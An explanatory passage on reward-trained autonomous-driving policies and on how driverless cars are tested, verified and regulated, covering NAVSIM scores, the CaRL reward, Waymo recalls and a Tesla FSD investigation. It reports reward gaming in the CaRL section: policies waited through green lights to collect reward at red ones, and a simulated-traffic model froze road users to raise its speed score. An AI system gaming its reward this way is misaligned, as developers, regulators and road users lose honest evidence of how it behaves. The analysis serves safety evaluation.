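The choice of reference also matters. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang et al., 2026) penalises divergence from the previous version of the policy during training. This limits each step, but many small steps in the same direction can still add up. For simulated racing, *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (Ju, Tauberschmidt et al., 2026) instead sets a minimum similarity to professional drivers and adjusts the weight on imitation during training to maintain it.

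Lian and colleagues use a common algorithm that compares a group of plans for the same scene. If $r_i$ is the reward for plan $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose three of four plans crash and score 0, while the other scores 1. The good plan's advantage is 1.73. If three plans instead score 0.90 and the other scores 0.91, the best plan's advantage is still 1.73. Once a policy avoids obvious failures, small quirks of the scoring formula can therefore affect training as strongly as collisions did earlier.

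### Higher scores and worse driving

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares published driving models before and after training on rewards. It uses the NAVSIM benchmark, whose original score combines progress, time to collision and comfort, then multiplies the result by penalties for collisions and leaving the road. In the table, every column except the last runs from 0 to 1, and higher values are better. The last column measures how uneven a plan is by how far its points move when each is averaged with its neighbours.

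| Model | Score | Correct direction of travel | Lane keeping | Unevenness of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.993 → 0.982 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.11 → 0.29 m |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.996 → 0.995 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.12 → 0.21 m |
| DiffusionDrive, versions 1 and 2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.994 → 0.985 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.10 → 0.39 m |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.967 → 0.982 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.16 → 0.13 m |

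The score gives no weight to the direction of travel. To confirm this, Zhu and colleagues shifted plans sideways so that the car drove an average of 8.8 metres the wrong way while the other scored quantities stayed nearly the same, and the average score changed by about 0.00002. ReCogDrive's direction of travel may have worsened simply because the reward did nothing to preserve it, so this doesn't prove that the model learned to exploit the omission. NoRD improved on every measure in the table, but it started with the lowest score and had the most room to improve.

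A more serious problem appeared when the models drove in closed loop. Zhu and colleagues ran the same 288 scenes both with a controller that steered a simulated vehicle along each plan, smoothing out some of the plan's unevenness, and with the car moving exactly as planned. Reward training raised Qwen-Drive's score from 0.70 to 0.83 with the controller but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.40 without one. Both versions of ReCogDrive showed the same reversal, while NoRD improved in both setups.

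In an earlier set of runs without the controller, 83% of the reward-trained Qwen-Drive's plans included slowing down over the next half second. But the model made a new plan every half second, and in 196 of 287 scenes each new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had for the same moment. The imitation-trained version did this in only one scene. Someone who inspected the reward-trained model's plans one at a time could have concluded that the car would slow down, but it kept going too fast and often left the road.

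Adding more terms to the score doesn't remove every trade-off. Lian and colleagues used a reward-trained branch to improve TransFuser's plans. On NAVSIM's extended score, which includes direction and traffic lights, the total rose from 79.7 to 86.6, but the part measuring comfort across successive plans fell from 87.7 to 74.2.

Drifting away from recorded human driving can also be an improvement, because the recorded drivers sometimes break traffic law. The NAVSIM recordings include a driver on the wrong side of the road in Singapore and another who turns left against a traffic light in Las Vegas. In scenes where the human driver scored badly, Lian and colleagues' method raised compliance with traffic lights from 70.4% to 77.5%.

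### Training on a reward alone

When training uses no human examples, the written reward has to specify everything the developers want. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) first tried the reward from Roach, an earlier planner. This reward compares the car's speed, position and direction with the values that hand-written rules recommend. A car stopped at a red light earned a steady reward because its speed matched the recommended value of zero. Lights in the simulator were red most of the time, so some policies learned to wait through the short green phase and collect the reward for the next red light. Many eventually stopped doing this, but still slowed down as they approached green lights.

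This is clearer evidence of gaming than a decline in an unscored quantity would be, because the unwanted behaviour directly raised the reward. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a similar case in simulated traffic, where an early version of a model improved its speed score mainly by making road users stand still.

The CaRL reward at each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

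Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor $p_{i,t}$ is 1 if the car follows a particular rule, such as the speed limit, and lower if it doesn't. A major violation ends the drive, and $T$ is an extra penalty for collisions and running red lights. The car can't earn more reward by waiting, because the percentages for each route add up to at most 100.

The resulting planner scored 64 on a set of routes in the CARLA simulator, compared with 62 for an imitation-trained planner and 73 for a rule-based planner that had special information about the scenarios. On nuPlan with reacting traffic, it scored 90.6, while the best imitation-trained planner in the comparison scored 82.7. CaRL received an exact description of the scene from the simulator, so these results don't cover driving from cameras.

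Even when a written reward stays the same, changing a training setting can drastically change how the car drives. When Jaeger and colleagues increased the number of examples per training update from 256 to 1,024, the average score fell from 34 to 2 with the Roach reward and rose from 21 to 38 with their own.

The teacher in cloning can also be a program trained on rewards. *DriveZero* (2026) trains a camera-based policy on such a program's drives instead of a human's, and *OPTED* (2026) uses one to correct a policy that first learned from people. Developers know the teacher's reward formula, so they can use it to score the teacher, the original policy and each later version. They can't do this when a policy copies thousands of human drivers whose motives are unknown.

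### Why Waymo's cars became more assertive

The best-documented change in driving style on public roads is Waymo's. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, collected accounts from passengers, residents and police in the San Francisco area, where the cars had a reputation for extreme caution. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed this to expand in a busy city because overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

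| Reported behaviour | Who reported it | What Waymo said |
|---|---|---|
| Less hesitation in traffic | Passengers and residents | Intended |
| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck | Waymo | Intended |
| Rolling through a stop sign | A resident, who heard it from a friend | The cars are designed to stop fully |
| Making an illegal U-turn | Police officers who saw it | No comment on specific incidents |
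| Passing stopped school buses | A school district and a recall report | A fault, which led to a recall |

electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) states that Waymo had confirmed these kinds of observations. That goes too far, since Ludwick confirmed the general change but not the individual violations. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* adds an observation by the engineering professor William Riggs, who saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. These accounts can establish that something happened, but not how often the cars did it before and after an update.

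The school-bus failures are the best public example of what may be an unintended change. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a filing with the US road-safety regulator, covers software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. In one September incident, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The dates suggest that the August release introduced the fault, but they don't show which change caused it.

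Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that all 3,067 affected vehicles had the corrected software by 17 November. But in a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the Austin school district said that five of its 19 incidents happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November about software updates. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, or the correction may have been incomplete.

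The push for assertiveness may have caused the school-bus failures, but no public evidence establishes this. A policy trained to wait less behind stopped trucks might also wait less behind stopped buses, especially if it relies on the same cues for both. Waymo could test this by running the August release and the one before it on matched scenes with trucks and buses, and checking whether waiting times fell for both.

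In a later recall, Waymo described a fault in terms of priorities. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it explains that its cars could drive at speed into motorway construction zones, partly because of "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". According to NHTSA's record of the remedy, the corrected software recognises the zones better and gives them higher priority. Waymo intended this change, but it is unclear from the description whether the old priority was a written rule, a learned score, or just how engineers summarised the car's behaviour.

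Tesla has let drivers choose between driving profiles such as Chill and Hurry. A driver who switches profiles can deliberately change the driving style within the same release. Drift would mean that the car drives differently in Chill after an update, so a fair comparison between releases has to use the same profile. US regulators have investigated traffic-law violations by Tesla's system, but a violation in one release doesn't show whether the previous release drove better.

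Neither company appears to publish results for successive releases on the same scenarios. Such results would be most useful if the company listed its intended changes before running the tests. For Waymo's 2025 updates, that list would have included crossing a double line to pass a stopped truck, but not driving past a school bus with its stop arm out. Even a few new school bus failures would have been a reason to hold back the release.

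## How much can passing such tests prove?

A few failures at school buses can justify holding back a release, but a clean result is harder to interpret. Suppose Waymo stages 300 encounters with a stopped bus, and the car waits every time. A car that illegally passes one bus in 200 would still have about a 22% chance of making no mistakes in 300 encounters. For a car that passes one in 100, the chance is about 5%.

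If the trials are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 0.05. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 encounters without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is 1%. If Waymo's cars met 1,000 stopped buses a day, ten illegal passes a day would still be consistent with the test.

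### Miles without a death

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer needs $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$ miles without a death, or about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

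Estimating the rate takes much longer than bounding it. A developer has to observe about 96 events to estimate it to within 20%. The table applies Kalra and Paddock's formulas to three kinds of event, and the figures in its last column hold if the cars are exactly as safe as human drivers.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to show a rate no worse than this | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% |
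|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

A test fleet can therefore drive enough miles to test injury and crash rates, but mostly not death rates. A single death during the test would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Even 200 million miles without a death, roughly the driverless distance Waymo reported in 2026, would not rule out a rate as high as 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles.

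Tesla's customers drive much further than that, but the driver is supposed to be watching and ready to take over. Their record measures the system and the driver together, so it can't show how the system would do alone.

The formula also assumes independent trials, but a learned policy's failures often cluster. Suppose a policy misreads the lights at certain junctions and always fails there. After 3,000 clean passes through 3,000 randomly chosen junctions, the share of bad junctions is probably below 0.1%. If the same 3,000 passes cover only 30 junctions, the share could still be almost 10%.

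The mix of situations matters for the same reason. If every school-bus test includes a stopped car ahead, the policy may be responding to that car rather than to the bus, and the bound does not apply to a bus on an empty road.

### Starting again after an update

Strictly, the count of clean miles belongs to one release. A developer could carry evidence over to the next release by showing that the two seldom drive differently. If they differ on a fraction $q$ of miles, then at worst every difference is a failure, and

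$$p_{\text{new}} \leq p_{\text{old}} + q$$

Suppose testing supports an upper bound of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for the old release. To keep the new release's bound within twice that figure, the developer would have to show that the two releases drive differently on fewer than one mile in 92 million. Retraining usually changes a network's output at least slightly in most situations, so the developer has no realistic hope of showing this for a cloned policy. The developer has to argue instead that nearly all the differences are harmless, using engineering judgement and new tests as well as the miles driven by the old release.

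Waymo's school-bus recall shows what can go wrong. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that NHTSA has opened a query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents happened after the November 2025 correction. The agency wants to find out whether the correction worked and what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

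Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate unless we also know how many stopped buses the cars met. If they had met 3,000 since March, and every violation had led to a citation, the failure rate would probably be below one in 1,000. Police and bus cameras don't catch every violation, so the true limit would be higher.

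### Making rare events common

A simulator can produce dangerous situations far more often than the road does, and correct for it afterwards. In this technique, called importance sampling, engineers draw the conditions $x_i$ of each run from a distribution $q$ that favours danger, then weight each crash by how much more often the simulator produced those conditions than the road would:

$$P(\text{crash}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{crash}_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

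Here $p$ is the distribution on real roads, and $\mathbb{1}[\text{crash}_i]$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose the car ahead brakes violently in one encounter in 100,000, and the engineers make it do so in half of 10,000 simulated encounters. If 50 of those end in a crash, each crash has a weight of 0.00002, and the estimate is one crash in 10 million encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about 500 million encounters to produce 50 crashes.

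Real gains are smaller, because engineers don't know in advance which conditions are dangerous. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that searches for these conditions in simulated motorway traffic. The method was 2 to 20 times as efficient as ordinary simulation.

The estimate can be only as accurate as $p$. If drivers brake violently three times as often as the engineers assumed, the true crash rate from that cause is three times the estimate. The estimate also omits any kind of failure that the simulator never generates, however common it is on the road. The doubts about simulated counterfactuals apply here too, such as whether the simulated road users react as people would. Rare-event simulation makes up for a shortage of real miles with assumptions about traffic that somebody has to check,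 whereas an estimate from real miles needs no model of traffic.

### Proving instead of testing

A proof could cover every input, and engineers have produced such proofs for small networks. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we know which units are at zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, which a program can check exactly. But $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ combinations, so checking them all can become impractical for larger networks.

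Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found a way to rule out most combinations without examining them. They tested it on networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 such units, which gives up to $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) combinations. They proved, for example, that one network gives the all-clear whenever the other aircraft is far enough away. The program also found inputs that violated some other desired properties.

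Each of those networks receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. NVIDIA's 2016 steering network, small by today's standards, receives nearly 40,000 numbers for every image. Faster methods avoid the combinations by calculating a range for each unit, but these ranges don't capture how units depend on one another. If two units always produce the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the calculated range runs from −1 to 1. Over many layers, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

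The other problem is stating what to prove, and faster computers wouldn't solve it. "Give the all-clear if the other aircraft is far away" is easy to write as a formula when distance is an input, but "Brake if there is a pedestrian ahead" would need a formula that picks out every possible image with a pedestrian ahead, and nobody has one. Researchers therefore often prove something narrower, such as that the steering hardly changes if no pixel in a particular photograph changes by more than 1%. Such a proof covers only slight noise in one scene, and it doesn't show that the original steering was sensible.

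Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) partly solved this problem in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They trained a second network to produce the image the camera would see from a given position and heading, then connected it to the controller. The combined network takes only a few numbers as input, so they could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre. The guarantee holds for images the second network can produce, so it covers rain only if those images include rain. City streets vary far more than runways, so a similar guarantee for driving would have to cover a much wider range of images.

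A checker around the network is easier to prove things about than the network itself. The proofs for the following-distance rule apply to whatever path the learned policy proposes, as long as their assumptions hold. But the checker usually gets its measurement of the gap from a trained detector, whose reliability has to be estimated statistically. If the detector misses a stopped vehicle once in 10 million encounters, the checker can't correct those misses, and showing that the detector is that good would take 30 million encounters without a miss.

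### How the law judges driving

Courts don't need a theory of drivers' objectives to convict them of bad driving. In Britain, careless driving means driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous driving means driving far below it. A court can judge this by comparing what the defendant did with what a competent and careful driver would have done.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends this standard to machines. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The Act defines "legally" as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so it allows some infractions, but a company has to show that they are rare.

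A fleet can meet a level of safety and still fail a standard of conduct. It may injure fewer people per mile than careful drivers do, yet occasionally do something no careful driver would, such as driving past a school bus while a child is crossing. Most parents wouldn't excuse that incident on the grounds that the fleet's injury rate is low, even though one incident doesn't show that the rate is high. Regulators therefore need a position on both injury rates and individual conduct.

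Most of the Act depends on further regulations. Under the timetable the government announced in June 2025, permits for small driverless taxi and bus pilots are available from spring 2026, and the full scheme for authorising vehicles is due in the second half of 2027. In late 2026, "careful and competent" is therefore a standard in statute, but the authorisation scheme that will apply it is not yet in place.

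Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Such a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible, record safety data in the car, and keep reporting on performance after the cars are on the road.

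The central document is a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, describes it as a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to minutes collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, one of the drafting group's chairs explained that the drafts rely more on this argument and on monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

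Requiring a safety case instead of a fixed test is sensible for a cloned policy. Developers would be tempted to train for a fixed test, and no affordable test could establish a death rate. A safety case can combine a proof about the checker, simulations of rare events and a few million real miles, with monitoring to catch what these missed. Its weak points are the assumptions that connect this evidence, such as the assumption that simulated pedestrians behave like real ones. Monitoring tests those assumptions, but only on public roads after approval. A manufacturer can make the case without stating the network's objective, although evidence about which cues the network follows would help justify relying on the tests in new places.

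Neither of the two UN instruments works as a single worldwide law. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. UN News expected the new rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. That looks too early for No. 185, because the underlying 1958 agreement gives governments six months from formal notification to object, which runs to at least late December 2026. The regulation then takes effect on the date written into it for every party that hasn't opted out (United Nations treaty notice, 2026).

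The parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a different group of countries, including the United States and China, which must turn it into national rules before it is binding. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the US delegate planned to publish the draft for public comment and that China was preparing a national regulation with more detailed requirements. In November 2026, GlobalAutoRegs' listings for the forum's next session still included a guidance document on the evidence manufacturers should provide.

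### Tesla and the red lights

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mostly acts when something seems to have gone wrong. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires an attentive driver. The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

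Most reports described cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes, for example during a turn or by crossing a double yellow line. Six of the red-light cases ended in a crash. Because a human driver is legally responsible throughout, the agency focused on whether the system gave drivers enough warning to step in.

By December the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla how far its cars had driven with FSD engaged, what had caused the incidents and which software changes might be relevant. For each crash, it requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing how the system read any traffic light and what movement it planned.

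Tesla took months to answer NHTSA's questions. It searched its records for words that might describe a violation, and in January 2026 it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Many of those records had nothing to do with traffic violations. In a second memo with the same title, dated 20 March, NHTSA gave Tesla until 17 April to finish supplying data and explanations for the crashes.

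The case was still a preliminary evaluation then, and it appears to have remained one since. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, moving to the next stage, an engineering analysis, means that the agency has found signs of a real and significant problem. A separate investigation into FSD crashes in glare, dust and fog reached that stage in March 2026. Even if NHTSA closed the case, that wouldn't clear the system. When it closed another Tesla investigation, it wrote that the closure "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist".

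### What the agency could infer about cause

The 58 reports don't give a failure rate, because they don't show how many miles were driven or how many violations went unreported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Tesla's customers had driven 3 billion miles with FSD engaged. That would be one report every 52 million miles. But most people who notice their car creeping through a red light don't report it to the government. If only one violation in 1,000 were reported, there would be a violation every 52,000 miles. NHTSA asked for the mileage, and Tesla's own records could help count the unreported violations. In the low-visibility case, though, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) notes that limits in the company's data and labelling may have hidden some crashes.

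The reports contain some evidence about cause. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so the agency concluded that the problem might be repeatable. Random errors would rarely cluster at one junction, which suggests that something about the place caused the incidents, such as the position of its lights or a mistake in the map. In some cases the car stopped completely and then drove on while the light was red. It had probably stopped for the light or for other traffic, so a failure to detect the light is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

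The timelines that the agency requested could narrow things down further.

| What the log shows | Where the fault probably lies | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Light read as green, plan to go | Perception | What made the system misread it |
| Light read as red, plan to go | Planning | Whether the plan ignored the light or followed another cue |
| Light read as red, plan to wait, car goes | Vehicle control, or the driver's foot | Which of the two it was |

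In the middle case, the car might have been following the traffic in the next lane, which had a green arrow. The light shown on the driver's screen doesn't prove that the car knew its own light was red and decided to run it. In an end-to-end system, that display may come from an output that has little influence on the path, just as an obstacle could be detected from Alpamayo's internal activity even though its plan ran into it. Logs of what happened aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so Tesla's engineers would have to rerun the recording with the neighbouring cars removed and see whether the plan changes.

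Outsiders can learn even less. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents in the low-visibility file were either fully redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction. Hill and Parkinson (2026) also found redactions in federal crash records, as they report in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

The agency can establish that a car ran a red light, and seek a recall if the risk is unreasonable, without knowing the cause, but it needs to know the cause to judge a repair. Tesla has already taken some action at the Joppa junction. If it corrected a map entry there, a junction with the same layout in another state may be as dangerous as before. If it retrained the network, the car's behaviour may have changed at every junction in the country, and miles driven without incident on the old release can't show whether the new behaviour is better.
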